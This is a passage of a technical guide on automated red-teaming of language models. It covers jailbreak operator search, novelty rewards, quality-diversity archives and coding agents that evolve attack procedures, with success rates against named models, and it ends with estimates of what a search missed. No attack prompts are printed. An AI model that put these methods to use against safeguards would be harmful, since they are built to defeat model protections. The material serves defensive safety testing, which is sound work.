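This attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on prompts from a similar attacker that worked without repairs. That second attacker succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on the first attacker's prompts. Training with repairs took 6% longer. The method requires permission to retrain the target, and it was tested only on targets with at most seven billion parameters.

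Tava's repairs only delayed the narrowing, by about six attacker updates. One likely reason is that Tava kept training the same attacker, while Yun and colleagues reset theirs after each repair. Tava's repairs were also small, at about 12 training steps each. A team that repairs its model between searches should therefore probably reset its operator scores and seed pool.

### Removing solved questions and blocking repeats

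The easiest way to keep the search from narrowing is to remove each question once an attack succeeds on it. This distorts operator scores, because later operators face harder questions. It also makes judge errors permanent. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the search has a 63% chance of wrongly removing an unbreakable question within 100 attempts. A second judge should confirm each success before the search removes the question. Removal also doesn't stop one technique from breaking every question in turn.

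Blocking exact repeats adds almost no overhead but is easy to get around. Zymet and colleagues' system never reused a successful combination of request and tactic, but the aggressive bandit could still return to the same request with a different tactic. Limiting each request to one success would have freed about three quarters of the bandit's successful attempts for other requests.

A search can also block near-duplicates, meaning prompts whose similarity to an earlier one exceeds a threshold. At the end of Tava's three runs, only 13% to 21% of attacks counted as near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.95, although the attacks had lost more than a third of their spread. A filter at that threshold would have missed most of the narrowing.

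Lowering the threshold creates a different problem, because similarity mostly reflects the topic. In one comparison in *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of attacks with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it only to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. A strict filter would therefore block a new technique on an old request before an old technique on a new request. To deal with this, *CoFiBreak* removes the part of each embedding that identifies the request. A rougher method is to subtract the average embedding of all prompts for that request.

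### Rewarding novelty

A novelty reward gives an operator more credit for a success that differs from earlier ones. A simple version is

credit = success × (1 − highest similarity to an earlier success),

where success is 1 or 0. Suppose operator A succeeds 20% of the time with prompts that have a similarity of 0.9 to earlier successes, and operator B succeeds 10% of the time with a similarity of 0.5. A's average credit is 0.02 and B's is 0.05, so the search would favour B.

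The formula multiplies the two parts because, if it added them, an operator that never succeeded but wrote strange prompts with a similarity of 0.1 would earn 0.9, while A would earn 0.3.

Song and colleagues trained an attacker with two novelty rewards, one for strategies that its other attempts neglected and one for unusual content. They gave these rewards only to attacks above a threshold of effectiveness. When they set the threshold to zero, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the success rate of single attacks fell from 67% to 41%. The attacker broke 93% of the questions within five attempts at the chosen weight for the novelty rewards, but only 73% at about twice that weight. These tests used only 30 questions.

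With the threshold in place, the attacker succeeded about as often on its training target as SEMA, a similar attacker trained only for success. On GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA across the same number of successful attacks. The extra judging during training cost about $24 per run.

Other results are more mixed. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) penalised attacks for resembling a reference set. Attack success fell slightly on the kinds of task used in training and rose on others, but with some settings the training collapsed for no clear reason. *PIPETTE* (2026) found that attackers could earn novelty rewards by rewording a few strategies. It therefore rewards strategies the search has not yet covered, and updates its list of known strategies as it runs.

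In an operator search, an operator earns less credit for novelty as the list of earlier successes grows, even if it works as well as before. The selection rule therefore needs to discount old scores, or it will favour the operators it used first.

### Reserving budget for each risk category

A quota guarantees each risk category some of the search's attempts. Suppose a search has 4,000 attempts and ten categories, and attempts succeed 20% of the time in one category and 2% in the other nine.

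| Use of the budget | Expected successes | Tries per hard category | Chance of no success in a given hard category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything on the easy category | 800 | 0 | 100% |
| Half on the easy category, half shared equally among all ten | 476 | 200 | 2% |
| Everything shared equally | 152 | 400 | Below 0.1% |

The middle option gives up 40% of the successes but is likely to find failures in nearly every category. Unlike a novelty reward, a quota needs no similarity measure, but it protects only the categories on the builder's list.

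The experiment closest to a quota is in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026), which grouped prompts by similarity instead of by risk. Its evolutionary search stopped using a group's prompts as parents after seven generations without improvement, and some versions also limited each group to 25 prompts. Each version ran ten times with 2,000 evaluations, and the 50 best prompts became more alike in all of them.

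How the search measured similarity strongly affected coverage. One version typically ended with 55 groups and another with two. Both reached the same median score, so a builder who looked only at the scores would have missed the difference. Among the highest-scoring results, the first version had 21 groups on 20 topics. The second had 70 ungrouped prompts on seven topics, and almost half of those prompts came from a single seed.

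### Archives that keep the best prompt of each kind

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, brought archives to red-teaming. *RainbowPlus* (2025) explains that Rainbow Teaming uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that stores prompts in a grid. One side of the grid might list risk categories and the other attack styles. The search alters a stored prompt, tests the result and identifies which cell it belongs in. It stores the new prompt there if the cell is empty or if the new prompt scores higher than the existing one.

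Prompts compete only with others of the same kind, so a weak attack in an unexplored category survives and can become a seed, even if the search has hundreds of stronger attacks in other categories. In a search with learned operators, the builder can reward an operator only when it fills an empty category or improves on the best attack in one, so that repeats get no reward.

A larger grid needs more attempts. With ten risk categories and ten styles, 4,000 attempts allow 40 per cell. If 2% of attempts in a cell succeed, the search has a 55% chance of finding at least one success there. A grid of only the ten risk categories would allow 400 attempts per cell, making a success almost certain at the same rate.

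Later systems included Ruby Teaming, which added a memory of earlier prompts, and Ferret, which added a way to rank candidates by effectiveness. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) stores attack strategies in the archive instead of prompt texts and labels each cell by strategy and encoding. This helps defenders sort the results but leaves a smaller space to search.

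*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) scores an archive by its coverage, which is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and its QD-score, which is the sum of the harmfulness scores of all stored prompts. Both measures can mislead. An archive with 30 prompts that each score 0.9 and one with 60 prompts that each score 0.45 have the same QD-score of 27, although the second may contain no real failures. A red team should count a cell as filled only after a confirmed success.

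### What to log and how it can mislead

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator entropy | −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K, where pᵢ is operator i's share of uses. Equal use gives 1, and a single operator gives 0. | Prompts can become alike while operator use stays even. |
| Distinct questions | Number of test questions with at least one confirmed success | One technique may have broken them all, and scattered judge errors look like variety. |
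| Clusters | Number of groups of similar successful prompts | The number depends on the grouping method and on how many successes there are. |
| Similarity | Average cosine similarity between successful prompts for the same question | It changes with prompt length as well as technique. |
| Filled cells | Share of archive cells with a confirmed success | A classifier may put similar attacks in different cells. |

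Cluster counts are the least reliable of these. Shelar and Desell sorted the same 3,139 prompts with four combinations of similarity measure and grouping method and got between 10 and 463 groups. Zymet and colleagues found 24 clusters among the aggressive bandit's successful requests and 14 among the subtle bandit's. The aggressive bandit was more repetitive, but it had almost three times as many successes to divide into clusters.

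Embedding similarity should be corrected for length, because embeddings of longer prompts tend to be more alike. The attacks in Tava's runs grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and comparing only prompts of similar length reduced the measured loss of spread from about 38% to about 30%. Counting shared three-word phrases can't replace embedding similarity, because that count hardly changed in Tava's later runs while the attacks' meanings converged.

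Published diversity scores are also hard to compare. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reported that its attacker scored higher on diversity than an older system, AutoDAN-Turbo, on all eight targets. Song and colleagues later compared the two on the same benchmark using four versions of another diversity score, and each system scored higher on two.

A team should also log these measures for the random arm of its test, because they mean little without a baseline. It should keep checking them throughout the run. In one of Tava's runs, the attacks were still more varied than at the start when the attacker was already breaking 92% of the questions within eight attempts. The attacks narrowed only later.

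| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successes keep rising, but the number of distinct questions does not | The search is repeating known failures | Limit the successes per question |
| One operator gets most of the uses, and new questions become rare | The rule committed too early or found one easy weakness | Use all operators equally for a while, then raise the probability floor |
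| Operator entropy stays high, but prompts for the same question become more alike | Most seeds descend from a few ancestors | Return to the original seeds and limit the descendants of each |
| Many new prompts share an opening or a format | One template has taken over | Block it for a few hundred tries and see whether success falls much |
| One risk category supplies most successes | That category is easier, or the judge is more lenient there | Check a sample by hand, then set quotas |
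| Novelty rises while confirmed successes fall | The search is earning credit for odd but harmless prompts | Pay for novelty only after a confirmed success |

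## Extending the operator set and stating what the search could not find

Even a search that spreads its attempts evenly can try only the prompts in its reachable set, which contains every prompt that some sequence of its operators can produce from the seeds. The selection rule changes how soon the search finds these prompts. It cannot add prompts to the set, but it can remove some by permanently dropping an operator.

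A very large reachable set can still omit many attacks. With 77 seeds and five deterministic operators, chains of up to three operators produce 11,935 prompts, more than many budgets cover. But if every operator writes a single message, the set contains no multi-turn conversations.

### A problem that needs two operators

Lehre and Özcan, in *A runtime analysis of simple hyper-heuristics*, studied a test problem called GapPath, which shows how a missing operator affects a search. The search has to turn a string of 0s into a string of 1s, working from left to right. Each added 1 raises the score steeply, except that strings with one, four, seven and so on 1s are gaps with a very low score. The search keeps a new string only if it scores at least as high as the current string.

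From zero ones, the search therefore has to flip two particular bits at once to cross the first gap. It then needs a single flip to get from two ones to three, then a double flip again, and so on. An operator that flips one bit never gets past the start, and one that flips two gets stuck at two ones.

With 33 bits, the two-bit operator makes the right jump once in 528 tries, and the one-bit operator makes the right step once in 33. The path has 11 steps of each kind, which gives these average running times.

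| Way of choosing | Evaluations needed |
| --- | --- |
| Either operator alone | Never finishes |
| One-bit operator 97% of the time | 192,000 |
| Uniform random choice | 12,300 |
| Best fixed mixture (one-bit operator 20% of the time) | 9,100 |
| Right operator at every step | 6,200 |

Perfect selection takes half as long as random choice, but no selection rule can make up for a missing operator.

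The two operators get stuck for different reasons. The one-bit operator could in principle produce any string, and two of its flips in a row do the same as one two-bit flip. It gets stuck because the search discards the string produced by the first flip. The two-bit operator always changes the number of ones by two or not at all, so it can never get from zero ones to 33, no matter which strings the search keeps.

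A prompt search can get stuck when one rewrite has to weaken an attack before another can strengthen it, and keeping some weaker candidates may solve this. If a failure takes three turns to produce and the operators only write single messages, the search can't find it without a new operator.

### A language model can write anything, but rarely does

Using a language model to do the rewriting may seem to remove this limit. When instructed to rephrase a prompt, the model could write almost any text, so nearly every message would be reachable.

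That is true in principle, but a search has a limited number of tries. If the model writes a certain kind of prompt once in a million rewrites, a search of 4,000 tries has a 0.4% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the model would have to write it about once in 1,300 rewrites. For planning purposes, a search of this size can't be relied on to find anything much rarer.

Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this objection in *h4rm3l*. They built a small programming language for attacks, with specific transformations written by people and two generic building blocks. One of the generic blocks can run any code, so the language covers every possible transformation of a text. Yet when the language model that wrote the attacks had only the generic blocks, its attacks succeeded much less often. It could still have written the missing transformations itself, but it didn't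 find equally good replacements in the time it had.

*Claudini* (2026) gives similar evidence from coding agents that write attack algorithms. Unlike prompt rewriting, these algorithms need access to the target's internal calculations. The agents could write any program and use the internet. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error on its training task to 0.12 with a library of 33 earlier methods, but only to 2.12 with one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. The task also had a known shortcut, which only GPT-5.5 found.

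So the instructions and examples a designer supplies still largely determine what a search finds, even when a very capable model carries them out. The output format limits the search more strictly. If the search only sends the model's text as a user's message, the model can't produce an image or a tool description, however freely it rewrites the message.

### The price of a longer list

Adding operators makes random choice slower on LeadingOnes but can make a learner faster. Lissovoi and colleagues extended their analysis to operators that flip three or more bits. The learner, Generalised Random Gradient, keeps an operator until a whole learning period passes without a success. The table gives running times as multiples of n², where n is the length of the string.

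| Operators | Random choice | Learner, period of 5n | Learner, period of 50n | Perfect choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.465 | 0.424 | 0.423 |
| 3 | 0.653 | 0.468 | 0.406 | 0.405 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.481 | 0.399 | 0.398 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.496 | 0.396 | 0.395 |

Going from two operators to five makes the search 68% slower with random choice and 7% faster with perfect choice. Each added operator is best for only a short part of the search. For example, flipping five bits is best only until a fifth of the string consists of leading ones, and random choice keeps using it near the end, when it almost always fails.

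The learner benefits from a longer list only if it observes each operator for long enough. As the list grows, its run times fall with the longer observation period but rise with the shorter one. These times are upper bounds for extremely long strings, so they suggest this pattern but don't prove it.

In a red-teaming study, Mohammedalamen and colleagues extended GPTFuzzer's five operators with five more that earlier work had found effective, then trained two kinds of policy on each list. Both kinds did consistently worse with ten operators than with five. The evidence is limited, since the results appear only as curves and come from the same small models as the reward experiment.

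The two results are compatible. The list of ten operators included the original five, so a perfect policy could have ignored the new ones and done at least as well as before. The trained policies did worse because they had more to learn from the same number of tries. Mohammedalamen and colleagues give a similar explanation. The learning period in their experiment was similar to the shorter one in the table, while the theorem that favours longer lists assumes a much longer period.

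A new operator is worth testing only if it offers something the others lack. The crude learner from the budget estimate, which tries each operator 50 times, shows how many successes the extra testing can lose. With one operator that succeeded 20% of the time and four that succeeded 10% of the time, it got 165 successes in 1,000 tries. Adding five more operators at 10% would reduce that to about 140, because testing takes twice as long and the learner picks the wrong operator more often. But if one of the five new operators succeeded 30% of the time, the total would rise to about 205.

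### Composing, collecting and writing new operators

The easiest way to extend the list is to combine operators it already contains. If the search already applies operators in chains, a combined operator won't let it reach any new templates, but it can help the search cross a gap, as the two-bit flip does on GapPath. For example, an operator that expands a template and then shortens it skips testing the expanded version, which the search might have discarded.

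Doumbouya and colleagues automated the search for new combinations of transformations. In each round, the system gave a language model 15 existing combinations, and the model wrote 20 new ones. The system tested each new combination on five harmful requests and kept those that beat the pool's average. Choosing the 15 examples by their own success rate, or by the success of the combinations they had inspired, worked better than choosing them at random.

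The search produced 15,891 new attacks on six models from 2024, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. Many of these may have reached 40% by chance. If each estimate came from five requests and every attack had a true success rate of 10%, about 8% of all the attacks, or nearly 1,300, would still reach that level. The judge was also unreliable, since people agreed with only 72% of its harmful labels.

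Another approach is to start with few or no operators and collect strategies that work during the search, as AutoDAN-Turbo does. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes such an agent, which discovers strategies from scratch without a list of candidates. The designer's list no longer limits the search, but the attacker's own tendencies can. Zymet and colleagues note that attackers that find strategies by trial and error tend to end up with a narrow range of successes.

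The third approach has a model write new operators, as a generation hyper-heuristic does. In *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent started with 47 published attack procedures written as programs. It revised single procedures, combined pairs and invented new ones, keeping a result only if it outperformed its parents or, for an invented procedure, similar existing ones. It kept 65 of 72 candidates.

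Revision improved 44 of the 47 procedures and raised their average success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. Those figures come from the requests and models that guided the revisions, so they are probably too high. On 50 new requests, 11 of the best evolved procedures averaged 76.3%, compared with 38.5% for the five best originals. The advantage carried over to three models that the agent had not used during development, where the averages were 64.6% and 37.5%.

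*Claudini* also found large gains, with two separate runs producing algorithms that broke an open safety classifier on 75% and 80% of 40 new requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning earlier methods. The researchers suspect that new ideas were rare because their set-up required the agent to run a whole attack before it could judge an idea, so this may not be a lasting limit of the models.

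Both studies measured how often attacks succeeded, but neither counted the kinds of failure that only the new operators found. A team needs that count to tell whether new operators let its search find more kinds of failure. An operator that doubles the success rate on a known weakness speeds up the search without extending it to new ones.

Writing new operators also takes many queries. Ma and colleagues tested each candidate on 50 requests and four models, so testing all 72 once took at least 14,400 attempts. A team with 4,000 queries per search should write new operators between searches and reuse them. Combining two existing operators takes few enough queries to try during a search.

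### Keeping operators for what only they find

It is better to judge an operator by which confirmed kinds of failure would be missing without it than by its success rate. A team that goes by success rate will drop the operators that find rare failures. In this example, each of four operators has had 200 tries, and the search has found ten kinds of failure.

| Operator | Successes | Success rate | Kinds found | Kinds no other operator found |
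| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 20% | 6 | 0 |
| B | 24 | 12% | 5 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 10% | 5 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2% | 3 | 3 |

Dropping D, the operator with the lowest success rate, would lose three of the ten kinds. Dropping either A or C alone would lose none, but dropping both would lose two kinds that B and D missed. The team should therefore drop one operator at a time, starting with the weakest that finds no kinds that the others miss, and recount after each removal. Once C is gone, A is the only operator that finds the two kinds they shared.

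An operator's chance of finding a new kind of failure on its next try is roughly the number of kinds it found that appeared exactly once in the whole search, divided by its number of tries. If two of D's three kinds appeared once, its chance is 2/200, or 1%. If every kind that A found has appeared several times, A's chance is close to zero, despite its much higher success rate. Giving the next 200 tries to D instead of A would probably find one or two new kinds, but would produce about 36 fewer successes, nearly all of which would have been repeats.

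People should check D's four successes before the team relies on them. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would produce about two false successes in 196 failed tries, so about half of D's successes could be false.

A new operator can go through the same test. The team gives it 200 tries and admits it if it finds a confirmed kind of failure that the others have not. The existing operators should get 200 extra tries too, since they might have found the same failure with more tries. An operator that finds a new kind of failure in 1% of its tries has an 87% chance of passing. If an operator finds nothing new, the team can be 95% confident only that it would find a new kind in less than about 1.5% of tries.

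The counts don't credit an operator for templates that other operators later turn into successes, so an operator that rarely succeeds itself may still be useful. Ma and colleagues allowed for this by choosing which procedures to combine based on how well their descendants did. Before dropping an operator, a team can check for this effect by running the search without it.

A retired operator should stay in the library for the next target, because rankings change between targets. One evolved procedure succeeded 96.5% of the time during development but only 12% of the time on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another rose from 78% to 84%, the highest rate of any procedure tested on that model, so a team that had kept only the development winners would have discarded its best attack.

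### Estimating what the search missed

To estimate how many kinds of failure a search misses when it lacks a family of similar operators, a team can remove a family it already has, repeat the search with the same budget and count the kinds that disappear. If leaving out each of five families in turn loses one or two kinds, a sixth family that nobody thought of might well have added a similar number. This assumes that the unknown family resembles the known ones, so the estimate is rough at best.

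A search that lacks useful operators can miss many successful attacks. Goel and colleagues' search broke far fewer questions without its five new operators. Ma and colleagues tested a coding agent with different sets of procedures on 20 requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, allowing up to ten queries per request. The agent broke 5 requests with no library, 10 with the original procedures, and 15 with both the original and evolved procedures. A team that had only the original procedures would have reported that half of the requests were safe, although at least five of those ten could be broken. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test used only 20 requests and one target. A different agent gained less from the full library, breaking 10 requests with it and 6 without it.

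Comparing the search with human testers is another way to estimate how much it misses. Suppose people attack the same target independently and find 20 kinds of failure, 12 of which the search also found. This suggests that the search finds about 60% of all kinds, although with only 20 to compare, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If the search found 30 kinds altogether, the estimated total is 30/0.6, or 50. The real total is probably higher, because people and programs both tend to find the easy failures first.

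Comparing the search's findings with those of human testers can reveal failures the search could not reach, because people are not limited to its operators. The comparison works only if the testers have not seen the search's results and may use conversations, images or tools when the deployed system accepts them.

The third estimate needs only the search's own records. Good published it in 1953, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to software fuzzing. In the form given by Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, the chance that the next item is of a kind not yet seen is about

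n₁ / N,

where n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N the total number of items. If a search has found 120 failures and 12 kinds appeared only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 12/120, or 10%. The reasoning is simple. If someone removed one of the 120 failures at random, there would be a 10% chance that no other failure of its kind remained.

The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the total number of failures. With 12 such kinds among 120 failures, the estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 10%. If those failures came from 1,000 attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt shows a new kind of failure is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Neither figure is the number of kinds still missing, because a 10% chance could come from one fairly common kind or from hundreds of rare ones.

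The estimate depends on how finely the team divides failures into kinds, since finer divisions leave more kinds with a single example. Judge errors can also inflate it. In the example, 880 attempts produced no failure, and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of them would add about nine false failures. If each looked like a new kind, the estimate would rise from 10% to 21/129, or 16%.

### Why learning distorts the estimate

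The Good-Turing estimate assumes that every item comes independently from the same distribution. An adaptive search breaks this assumption. Suppose it finds the 120 failures, then concentrates on its best operator and finds 480 more of the common kinds. The estimate drops from 10% (12/120) to 2% (12/600), although the new failures give no information about the rare kinds.

Reusing successes as seeds has a similar effect. When a template exposes a new kind of failure, the search soon produces variants of that template, so that kind of failure no longer counts as seen once. If this happened to all 12, the estimate would fall to zero. Limiting repeats raises the estimate because it leaves more kinds with only one example.

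Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fuzzing without feedback greatly underestimated the remaining risk when fuzzers used feedback to choose their next inputs. With feedback, the chance of finding a particular error can rise as the fuzzer gets closer to it. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop the search when it needed to run many times longer.

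The simplest remedy is to reserve some queries for which the choice of seed and operator does not depend on earlier results. A team could use 1,000 of its 4,000 queries on the original seeds, choosing seeds and operators uniformly at random throughout, and calculate the estimate from those queries alone. These queries can also serve as a small random baseline.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a more formal method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if the team checks it after every test and stops when it is low enough.

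The method can also correct for adaptive sampling by giving each new kind of failure a weight of P/Q. P is the probability of the test under the distribution the team cares about, and Q is the probability with which the search chose it. For example, if uniform choice would use each operator 20% of the time, results from an operator the search used 80% of the time get a weight of 0.25, and results from one it used 5% of the time get a weight of 4.

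The correction requires known probabilities and a limit on the weights. The probability of choosing each operator is known, but the probability that the rewriting model would produce a particular text from a changing pool of seeds usually is not. The weights are therefore practical when the seeds stay fixed, and much harder to use once successful prompts become new seeds.

Li and colleagues tried the method on records of coding agents, where at most about a fifth of the sessions contained a failure. With perfect labels, they needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that fewer than 10% of future sessions would contain an unseen kind of failure. When a cheap judge did most of the labelling and people checked a sample, the number of human labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. A red team that wants this kind of guarantee should plan for thousands of tests.

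None of these corrections covers failures that the search cannot reach. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of an unseen failure shrinks towards zero as testing continues, but only for failures that can occur in the sampled distribution. A search that writes only single messages could run until its estimate was almost zero and still miss every failure that requires more than one turn. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) describes the same limit in software, where a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, and no general method can decide which code that is. A red team cannot list its unreachable prompts either, but it can list the formats, languages and numbers of turns that its operators never produce.

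### A claim that the evidence can support

A team's report should therefore say how it searched, what it found, how much the same procedure might still find and what the procedure could not produce. For the search in the examples, the claim could read:

The search sent 4,000 single-message English prompts to one version of the model, using 77 seed templates and five operators. It found 34 kinds of failure, and people confirmed every success. For 1,000 of these prompts, it chose seed templates and operators at random. These prompts produced 120 failures, with 12 kinds appearing only once, so about 10% of further failures found this way would be of a kind not seen among the 120. A second search of 4,000 prompts, without the operators that change a prompt's style, found 31 of the 34 kinds. Neither search could produce conversations, images or instructions hidden in a tool's output, so the results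 give no evidence about failures of those types.

Users don't choose their prompts the way the search does, so the 10% in this claim is not the chance that a user will meet a new failure. It also doesn't measure how serious the failures the search missed are. The claim applies only to the version tested, so if the model or its filters change, the team has to repeat at least the random attempts.

A search that finds no failures does not show that the model has none. After 1,000 independent random attempts without a success, the team can say with 95% confidence that the same procedure would succeed in less than 0.3% of attempts, provided the judge missed no successes. If the true rate were just below that limit, an attacker who ran the procedure 1,000 times would expect almost three successes.
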